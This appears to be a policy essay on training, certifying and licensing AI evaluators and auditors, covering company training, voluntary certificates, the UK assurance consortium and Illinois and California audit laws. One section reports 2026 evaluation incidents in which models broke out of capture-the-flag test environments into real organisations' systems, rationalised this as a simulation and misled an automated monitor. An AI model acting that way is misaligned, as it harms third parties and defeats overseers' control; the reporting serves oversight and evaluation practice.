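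These are alternatives, so the Code requires neither a doctorate nor three years in a job. They also describe a team, so a company testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus might pair a virologist who has never evaluated a model with an engineer who has evaluated dozens. The Code doesn't call for an examination or a course in evaluation, though it does call for companies to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The company decides, at least in the first instance, whether its team is good enough.

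The team also needs access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, a sufficient computing budget, and enough time, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks and methods. Even a well-qualified evaluator would probably learn little from three days with a restricted model.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The evaluators must know the risk well, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and respect commercial confidentiality. They must also be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. The exception for a failed search makes sense if qualified outsiders are scarce, but it also means that companies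 check themselves when too few people outside them are trained.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The same outside partner had built all the test environments involved. The incidents are relevant to training because the companies' case for providing it depends partly on their staff knowing this work better than anyone else.

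Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, Irregular. Neither had noticed it. The earliest of the four incidents was in January 2026, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three of the incidents by the next. The fourth was found in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed.

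The staff could evidently recognise the problem once they looked, since it took about a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. They seem to have lacked a procedure that required someone to look. Anthropic's own list of missing checks supports this. Nobody had carefully verified every route to the internet before the tests began or monitored the logs in real time, and both organisations could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. The instructions to the models also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

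A better syllabus might not have prevented this. The people who ran the tests may well have had every qualification on the Code of Practice's list, none of which covers checking a network connection. A one-page checklist might have helped more than additional doctoral training.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents is better evidence about judgement. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, its researchers had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had been biased towards reading real systems as simulated, and reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based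 on what the model said. The company had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, but its own specialists had still publicly taken the models' stated reasons at face value, which is the sort of mistake an experienced evaluator should learn to avoid.

The remedies are mostly tools and rules. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk tests to better-isolated environments, and began to tighten the criteria on which reviewers may dismiss a flag. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Among other things, the tester should:

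- verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- let the model probe the environment for weaknesses under close human supervision, still without internet access;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models look for other routes when it has none;
- state which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase the limits as instructions;
- monitor each run continuously and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

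Neither the July account nor the list of remedies from the end of August mentions training for staff. That may be reasonable. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and testers do such evaluations thousands of times, so no trained person could watch them all. But automatic monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the most serious incident because the monitor, too, accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. People still have to decide what the monitors should look for and whether to trust their results.

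The incidents provide some good evidence for in-house training. Anthropic had the transcripts, could rerun its unreleased models, and turned what it learned into working rules within about five weeks. An outside body writing a syllabus would have had to wait for the company to tell it what had happened. Independent testers can also have similar problems. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

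However, the failure arose between two organisations, and training Anthropic's staff would not have trained Irregular's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, and cites the outlet's earlier report that breaches at three AI companies involved the same vendor. If each company now writes its own rules for testers, a vendor with three clients may have to follow three sets of rules. That is a reason for the companies to agree on a common standard, as the American nuclear industry did for its operators.

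### The employer as examiner

A company that trains, employs and vouches for its safety staff also decides what counts as competent. Employees may come to think that good safety work is whatever lets the product ship on time, because their pay, promotion and next reference depend on managers with a commercial interest in shipping it. An employee who keeps finding reasons for delay may look difficult rather than skilled. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Someone has to make the final decision, but the group's competence matters less if the people it advises can overrule it.

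Even honest experts can give their employer weak evidence. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the claim rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The respondents knew both the model and the jobs, and supporters of in-house training would presumably trust them above any outsider. But METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that in its own earlier research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

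Supporters can reply that the companies should do the training and let outsiders check the results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. An accounting firm and a specialist in evaluating models might do this together once a year, using internal documents and interviews with staff. The paper cites research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management, though others may censor themselves. Reviewers can also leak secrets. One study it cites found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

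A reviewer who checks compliance will also find nothing wrong with untrained evaluators if the company's framework does not require any particular training. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Only an adequacy review would be likely to expose poor training.

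Outside checking of AI companies has grown quickly. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the OpenAI incident after six unpaid days on site, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work can show that a company's staff missed something, but it does not establish which of them are competent. A reviewer could test competence fairly directly, for example by planting an open internet connection in a practice environment and counting how many evaluators notice.

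Anthropic has gone further and given six METR researchers the same access as its employees. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard across the industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

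Bank examiners can also stay without the bank's permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four testing incidents initially ran for eight weeks, and any extension required both sides' consent. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but a company under more commercial pressure, or with more to hide, could refuse an extension.

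## The case for voluntary professional certificates

A mentor's reference is most useful to employers who know the mentor, and a job at an AI company means little to a client who doesn't know what the company expects of its staff. Supporters of voluntary certificates want a credential that strangers can rely on. A professional body would examine anyone who applied and publish the names of those who passed.

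A certificate is worth having only if people who can't do the job tend to fail the exam. Suppose that 300 strangers apply for a job and 60 of them could do it. If 80 per cent of the competent applicants and 20 per cent of the others hold a certificate, there are 48 certificate holders in each group. An employer who interviews only certificate holders then has a 50 per cent chance that any one of them is competent, compared with 20 per cent among all applicants. But if the exam is so easy that 70 per cent of the incompetent applicants hold the certificate, the chance is only 22 per cent. In both cases the employer turns away 12 people who could have done the job.

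An examination also has no quota, whereas a fellowship such as MATS has to turn most applicants away. The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, lets candidates sit its exams at home or at more than 6,000 test centres, according to its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026). A self-taught engineer in a city with no AI safety organisation can book a place without knowing anybody in the field.

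The argument is strongest for people who sell their services to many clients. A hospital that buys one audit of its diagnostic software a year can't give the auditor a three-month trial first. Groves and colleagues interviewed someone at a multinational consulting firm who had asked a smaller company to go through a demanding certification. Afterwards, the company could also do business with many of the consulting firm's peers. That certificate covered a company, but an individual auditor could benefit in the same way. Research employers need certificates less because they can offer candidates a trial or ask a colleague about them.

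### What the certificates cover

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing security, and Northeastern University in Boston offer the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate. The IAPP offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The details below come mainly from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, ISACA (2025), and Training Camp, a company that sells exam preparation.

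| Certificate | Part of safety work | Entry requirement | Examination | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISE | Securing and governing AI in organisations that build or use it | None | 60 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours; pass mark 80 per cent | No rule stated |
| AIGP | Governance: laws, risk frameworks and company policy | None | 100 questions, of which 85 count, in 2 hours 45 minutes with a break; pass mark 300 on a scale from 100 to 500 | Every 2 years, with 20 education credits and a fee |
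| AAIA | Auditing AI systems and the way organisations run them | A recognised audit or accounting qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours 30 minutes; pass mark 450 on a scale that ends at 800 | Every 3 years, with 10 hours of AI education a year |

*Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, a listing on the digital badge platform Credly, puts the certificate at the "foundational" level, despite the "expert" in its name. The Cloud Security Alliance runs the exam online, unsupervised and with notes allowed, so a candidate could put every question to an AI model. The exam has six questions on each of ten modules, and the pass mark is 48 out of 60. Unless the alliance also sets a minimum for each module, a candidate could get everything wrong on two modules, including the one that introduces AI security and safety, and still pass.

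The course may still be useful. *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program* (Schorr, 2025) announced it for the alliance as intended for developers, security staff, auditors and governance leads who already work with AI. Someone who has to protect a bank's chatbot from attack would need much of what the modules cover, such as the threats to a model at each stage of its life and the handling of private data. Schorr also distinguished an initial certificate of knowledge from a professional-level certification, and TAISE looks like the former. It costs $795 with the course, and nobody can buy the exam alone, so even people who already know the material have to pay for the teaching.

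The AIGP is for people who write and apply rules inside organisations. Its syllabus includes the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of NIST (the US standards agency), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. About 30 per cent of the questions describe a situation and ask what to do. The exam costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for non-members.

ISACA's AAIA, by contrast, adds to an auditor's existing qualification. Candidates originally had to be certified information systems auditors, certified internal auditors or certified public accountants, but ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* announced a wider choice. Governance and risk make up 33 per cent of the exam, the operation of AI systems 46 per cent, and auditing tools and techniques 21 per cent. The low share for auditing makes sense if every candidate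 is already an auditor. ISACA also has two related AI certificates, AAISM and AAIR.

Two smaller schemes also certify auditors. Groves and colleagues report that ForHumanity, a nonprofit, and BABL AI, a firm that has audited recruitment software, each train and certify people under their own programme. A client comparing their auditors with ISACA's must therefore compare the programmes too.

None of these certificates appears to test research or the evaluation of the most capable models. TAISE's module titles and the AAIA's three domains include nothing on designing a test for a dangerous ability or deciding whether a model has cheated. The much larger market for exams aimed at ordinary businesses may be enough to explain this. Methods for evaluating the newest models are also changing too fast for examiners to agree on correct answers, and it is unclear whether any written test could measure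 a researcher's judgement.

### How a sound certificate is built

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard that accreditation bodies use when they inspect organisations that certify people. IAPP lists four of its privacy credentials, but not the AIGP, as accredited under this standard by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American counterpart of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Training Camp attributes the AIGP's absence to its being new rather than to a lack of rigour, and thinks employers have hardly minded. However, Training Camp sells preparation for the exam, so it has an interest in that opinion.

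The work begins with a job analysis. The certifier asks people in the occupation what they do, how often they do it and how much harm a mistake would cause, then uses the answers to decide what to examine. The AAIA, for instance, gives 46 per cent of its exam to operations, or about 41 of the 90 questions. A job analysis helps the certifier justify such a figure and helps critics check it. But it can miss important tasks. An analysis of model evaluation made in 2025 could easily have left out checking whether a practice machine was connected to the internet, which nobody did carefully enough before the incidents at Anthropic.

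Specialists then write questions, and the certifier tries them out. Fifteen of the AIGP's 100 questions do not count towards the result, and examiners commonly use unscored questions as a trial. If the strongest candidates on the rest of the paper do no better than the weakest on a trial question, the question is probably ambiguous or irrelevant, and the examiners should drop it.

Many certifiers set the pass mark using the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff. Judges who know the job imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If they put the chances at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on three questions, the pass mark is the sum, 1.8 out of 3, or 60 per cent. When judges differ, the examiners average their estimates for each question before adding them up. If next year's questions are harder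 and the chances are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the pass mark falls to 1.5, and candidates face the same standard as before. Scaled scores similarly make results from different versions of an exam comparable, so 300 on the AIGP's scale does not mean that a candidate got 60 per cent of the questions right.

The result is less exact than it looks. On a paper with 20 questions of each of the original kinds, the pass mark would be 36 out of 60. If the answers are independent, the just-competent candidate's score has a standard deviation of √(20 × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24)), or about 3.6 marks, so that candidate would fail about 44 per cent of the time by chance. Examiners who worry more about passing a bad auditor than about failing a good one can raise the mark by a few points, but this will also fail more people who deserved to pass.

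TAISE's fixed pass mark of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are, because 80 per cent on easy questions may be a lower standard than 60 per cent on hard ones. The Cloud Security Alliance may, however, have chosen the questions to suit the mark.

The Angoff method also requires the judges to have the same job in mind. Suppose the exam includes a question on reading the log of a model's attempt to break into a server. One judge, who audits lending software for banks, thinks a just-competent practitioner would have a 0.3 chance of answering correctly. Another, who evaluates frontier models, thinks the chance is 0.9. The average of 0.6 describes neither job, so someone has to decide which job the certificate is for before the judges' estimates can be usefully averaged.

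Accreditation also requires some separation between teaching and examining. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explains that IAPP instructors know the topics but cannot see the exam papers or tell students whether a particular item will come up. Without such a rule, teachers whose students must pass would be tempted to teach to the exam. A separate exam is also fairer to outsiders, who can learn from free material and pay only for the test. TAISE lacks this advantage because it requires candidates to buy the course and exam together.

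A sound certificate expires, since a person who was competent in 2024 may not be now. Renewal usually requires further education. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, lists the AAIA as renewable through education credits, not another exam. Hours of education only show attendance, which may be enough for an auditor of slow-changing business software. But the IAPP introduced new versions of the AIGP syllabus in February 2025 and February 2026, and someone who passed in 2024 can apparently keep the certificate by collecting credits and paying the fee, without being tested on either version.

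### The British consortium

Britain is making the most deliberate effort of any country to build a profession around such certificates. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individuals, certifying procedures such as a bias test, and accrediting firms. It decided to begin with individuals.

Certifying procedures looked slow and expensive. Under an existing scheme for cybersecurity products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost deters many firms. A certified procedure is also hard to update, and people might take the certificate as evidence of a consensus on good practice that does not exist. Accrediting firms depends on technical standards, and there were few. Even for individuals, the government thought it too early to set up a regulated professional body, because nobody had settled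 which skills an AI assurance professional needs. It proposed to start with auditors, whose part of the market is relatively mature.

Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that all audit roles required knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the client's sector. People who audit governance also needed leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors needed a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Assurance firms were training auditors themselves because the relevant courses were expensive and rarely useful in practice. An examination alone will not solve that problem. If firms remain the only place to learn the practical side, certificates will mostly go to people who already work at one.

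In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding members are the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. No AI company is a founding member, but industry takes part through an advisory group that techUK runs.

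Within the year the consortium is supposed to produce:

- a voluntary code of ethics for practitioners, and a process for registering them;
- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires;
- an account of what information assurance providers need from the companies they assess;
- recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework work with foreign ones;
- recommendations for the growth of the profession, including whether it should use certification or registration.

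BCS describes a professional register as the likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code, so the register could arrive before any examination does. Its first members would then have promised to follow the code, and perhaps shown some experience, but clients may not realise that nobody has tested members' ability to audit an AI system.

The consortium had apparently published no finished code or framework by the start of December 2026. In September, techUK's *One year on*, the programme for an event about the roadmap, described work on the code, the framework and the information requirements as under way, and still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. In early December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* again described progress in general terms and asked the government to support flexible routes to certification.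 This is not yet a sign of failure, because six months is a short time for eight members with different interests to define a profession, but the consortium is already halfway through its first year.

BCS campaigns for registration as well as leading the consortium. In *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, O'Sullivan (2026) reported that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, had called in September for the AI industry to professionalise to give people confidence that the technology is safe. BCS has also published a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, summarised in Engineering Council's *Industry news*. In it, 82 per cent thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, and 75 per cent would trust an IT professional more if they were on a public register.

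The survey is good evidence that the public likes the idea of registration, but it is no evidence that registered people do better work. Most respondents probably had no view on what an AI auditor does. Many seem to want more than a voluntary scheme, since 85 per cent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should be required to register. Half thought that an independent body "such as BCS" should uphold the standards. This was lower than the other figures, even though the question was leading.

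### Who should certify

For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues carried out 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 with auditors, model evaluators and people involved in standards, training or certification. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. They expected it to make their services easier to sell and to keep out people without the necessary skills. But they too disagreed about who should do the certifying, and many proposed their own organisation.

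There is an obvious commercial motive to run the exam, since whoever does so collects the fees and decides which skills count. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees had conflicting incentives. Interviews with fifteen people who have a stake in the outcome cannot show that certification works, but the number who nominated themselves suggests that rival certificates will not merge on their own. Most interviewees wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to back certification in some form, and one named the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Groves and colleagues fear that without such backing, organisations with other motives could capture the profession.

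Competition between certifiers can keep prices down, and a body with a poor syllabus may lose candidates to one with a better syllabus. But competition favours the better syllabus only if employers can tell which it is. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said of existing certificates that "some of them actually imply some capability", but that it was hard to know which. If employers can't tell, candidates have an incentive to choose the cheapest and easiest exam, and certifiers have an incentive to offer it. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 would help by excluding the worst exams without forcing everyone to take the same one.

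A voluntary scheme can also do little about misconduct. A professional body can remove a dishonest auditor from its register, but the auditor may keep working for clients who do not check it. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against people who break professional norms, which would make the scheme's rules binding on anyone who had joined, though joining would still be optional.

Certifying individuals may not help a client judge a team. The interviewees named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management as the main areas of competence, and doubted that anyone would have deep expertise in all three. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. An exam that covers all three areas may therefore reward generalists, while a client who hires a firm needs to know whether its technical specialist and its lawyer can understand each other.

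### Certificates for novices

Experienced practitioners have little to gain from a certificate, because their clients already know them. Groves and colleagues point out that if these practitioners don't get certified, the certificate may become a sign that its holder is a novice. For example, if 4 of an occupation's 40 veterans and 36 of its 60 newcomers obtain the certificate, only 10 per cent of its holders are veterans, compared with 60 per cent of the people without it. An employer who wanted experience and knew nothing else about the applicants would do best to choose someone without the certificate.

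ISACA's entry requirement for the AAIA largely prevents this, since every holder already has a professional qualification. But it also excludes the outsiders certificates are supposed to help. A physicist who has taught herself to test language models can't obtain the AAIA unless she first qualifies as an auditor or accountant, however well she does in the exam. TAISE and the AIGP admit her, but a certificate open to everybody can't also be a sign of experience, so an employer learns less about hers from either one.

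One interviewee suggested one level of certificate for newcomers and another for people who already have experience in AI assurance. Groves and colleagues recommend a broader system of modular tracks, so that a person could qualify in technical testing, risk management or legal assessment and add others later. They cite the privacy profession, where people often begin with a general IAPP certificate and then take a specialised one for health care. They also cite British toxicologists, who must renew their registration every five years.

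Tracks would also reduce the danger that holders of general certificates overestimate what they are qualified to do. An auditor with a general certificate might approve a lending system without knowing the rules that apply to banks. If there were a separate financial track, both the auditor and the client could see that she lacked the relevant qualification. Countries could also recognise one another's tracks, so that auditors would not need a new certificate for each market. However, it is uncertain whether training in Colorado's AI law, for example, would adequately prepare an auditor to assess compliance with the EU's.

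The hardest problem is that the work changes quickly. New laws and new models can make parts of a syllabus irrelevant. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Taken literally, that means an evaluator who had mastered the earlier methods would know only a fifth of those needed for agents. A syllabus of general principles, such as statistics and risk management, would last longer, but it would give clients little evidence that someone could test an agent.

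A narrow track on frontier models would give the client much more information, but it would be expensive. Suppose a certifier spends $300,000 on analysing the job, writing the questions and setting the pass mark. That comes to $30 each for 10,000 candidates but $1,500 each for 200, before the cost of running the exam, and the certifier may have to repeat most of the work within a year or two. Groves and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise the uptake of certification. Without subsidies, a professional body that depends on fees will find it much easier to write another exam for the thousands of people who govern ordinary business software than for the few hundred who work on the most dangerous systems.

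## The case for publicly backed accreditation and licensing

A voluntary certificate helps clients identify a good auditor, but it doesn't stop a client who would prefer a lenient one from hiring one. Supporters of public accreditation and licensing expect such clients to be common in AI, because a dangerous model can hurt people who neither built it nor bought it. They want a body with legal authority to decide who may do the work and to stop people who do it badly.

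Suppose an AI company can buy a quick audit for $200,000 or a thorough one for $500,000, and the thorough one lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. The thorough audit costs $300,000 more but reduces society's expected losses by $1 million. If outsiders would bear 90 per cent of the loss, though, the company's own expected losses fall by only $100,000, so it will buy the quick audit even if it knows the thorough one is better.

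Courts could correct this by making the company pay for all the harm it causes. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) doubts that they will, because people who sue technology companies have had little success and AI complicates the legal questions of who suffered harm and who may sue. Even if they did, a company could not pay for an accident that costs more than it owns.

This reasoning applies far better to auditors than to researchers, because outsiders rely on an auditor's signature, while a failed experiment usually hurts nobody. Neither of the two main proposals would require a licence to do safety research.

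### An overseer for the auditors

Proposals for overseeing AI auditors often use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model. The PCAOB supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also selling it consulting services and feared losing a lucrative client. Andersen's accountants held state licences, so requiring a licence to enter the profession had not been enough to prevent this. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards and can fine or bar auditors. It also inspects a sample of their work, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the others.

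Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, made an early case for something similar in AI. They compared 13 audit systems, from organic food to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chose and paid an outside auditor, who had to be accredited. They also collected encouraging evidence on training. Teams inspecting supply-chain factories found significantly more violations if they had more training. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

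Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation by a professional organisation to a state licence, using "accreditation" to cover the approval of individual auditors as well as organisations. They expected demand for AI audits to grow quickly, and licensing tends to reduce supply. They also thought government agencies lacked the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems themselves. Finally, a government can still supervise a private scheme, as the United States did with accounting after Enron.

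The most detailed proposal since then is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers only companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors would get access to confidential information and check whether the companies' safety and security claims are true. Organisations that evaluate AI would set up credentials for auditors, and policymakers would create a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB.

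The basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. People without accreditation could take limited roles. In an audit of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, the lead auditor might hold an endorsement in capability evaluation and a virologist one in biosecurity. A doctoral student with no credential could analyse the test results but not lead the audit, and would learn on the job, much as an apprentice does. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to train academics in this way, because many have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

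The overseer would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials for serious failures. Government would have the final say over the standards, but the overseer would be a private body, so it could pay more than government salaries to help it compete for staff with the industry it supervises. To inspect an audit, it might give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat the work. Any differences between the two auditors' conclusions would show the overseer where to look more closely.

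Brundage and colleagues admit that the standards will be hard to write, because rigid ones encourage auditors to tick boxes and loose ones let companies shop around for a favourable opinion. They propose keeping the goals general and durable and revising the methods often. Credentials would then go out of date quickly, as voluntary certificates do.

### Licensing the engineers

Sharma proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete standardised training and show that they were competent. The profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field in which people use AI. Engineers who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose the right to practise, as doctors can.

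Sharma's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for the disease within months, and some built, tested and deployed one within four weeks. A review of 62 models meant to diagnose Covid-19 from chest scans or predict its course found none fit for clinical use, mostly because of poor data and weak methods. She blames engineers who either did not know how to build better systems or had employers who told them not to.

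A course and an examination could plausibly help with ignorance, because medical statisticians have long known how to avoid many of these errors. For engineers under pressure from their employers, the licence itself is supposed to help. A Lawfare article arguing for the same idea calls professional standards a shield against orders to build faster than the standards allow. An engineer who refuses to release an unsafe product today may lose her job to someone who will release it. If every possible replacement would also risk a licence by agreeing, the employer gains little by firing her. Mentors, voluntary certificates and company training can't offer this protection.

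But the proposal covers a very large number of people. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to one AI model, and a board would have to decide whose mistake caused the harm, which is much harder than in a case with one surgeon and one patient. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature.

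Her reply has some merit, since states licensed doctors long before medicine was a mature science. But a board needs correct answers to judge people against before it fails a candidate or takes away someone's livelihood. A voluntary body could develop those answers first, with much less harm to people it judged wrongly. Sharma's proposal came up at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, but the 2026 state laws on AI audits regulate auditors, not engineers.

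### What Illinois and California require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the leading AI developers. From January 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The law requires the auditor to have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But the developer chooses the auditor, so it is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is not much for companies of this size.

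California has taken almost the opposite approach, regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting certain AI audits from January 2029 without registering with the state. It covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities purely at the company's request would probably not have to register.

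To register, auditors must give the state a list of the laws they audit under, any certifications they hold, a description of their services and their standard operating procedure, but they do not have to pass an examination. Once registered, they must follow recognised standards where these exist, keep their records for ten years, and assign teams that together have the skills for the job. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

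This is a limited form of licensing, because the state can take away the right to practise but does not test whether someone is qualified to have it. The state must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The responsible agency may adopt further standards of competence, so a test could be added later.

The second law creates a voluntary tier. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It must consider whether their staff have enough technical knowledge, and it can suspend them for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on their competence. This amounts to accrediting firms. Companies have some reason to take part, because an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive,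 evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

Under an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, a state commission would have written both minimum standards and advanced ones for systems well above the minimum, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law is weaker, but the state may go further. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials to meet some of the deadlines in the two laws about a year early, and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the leading AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Mondaq calls California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, so it seems that no American state yet requires AI auditors to pass an exam.

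### The software engineering licence

The United States has already tried to license people who write software. The security expert Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the argument over whether to do so is decades old.

In 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers decided to license software engineers, as it already did civil and electrical engineers. Supporters argued that software now controlled aircraft, power stations and medical devices, and that the public could not judge its safety any better than it could judge a bridge's. Between 1985 and 1987, for example, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 had given six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors.

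The two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, had been working together to establish software engineering as a profession, including by writing a guide to what every software engineer should know. In 1999 the ACM's council came out against licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The ACM withdrew from the joint effort in 2000 because it thought the guide had become too closely tied to licensing.

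The ACM argued that nobody had yet established a body of knowledge that would make software safe, so a licence would give the public false assurance. It also thought the existing engineering licensing system suited civil engineers and would shut out many of the best software engineers. Candidates normally had to pass a general engineering exam that covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied. Nancy Leveson was among the experts who advised the ACM against licensing, and her investigation of the Therac-25 accidents makes it hard to dismiss her position as indifference to safety.

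Supporters carried on without the ACM. The national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013, after ten state boards asked for it. In its first five sittings, 81 people took the exam, although the country had more than a million software developers. The council last offered it in April 2019.

This low number is weak evidence about the exam's quality. Most American states do not require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's products, so almost no programmer needed to pass, and employers did not ask them to. A licence for AI auditors would avoid this problem if the law reserved a task for licence holders, such as signing the annual audit in Illinois. The ACM's objection about the body of knowledge would still apply, and it may be more serious in AI, where the systems change faster than software did in 2000.

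### What licensing has done elsewhere

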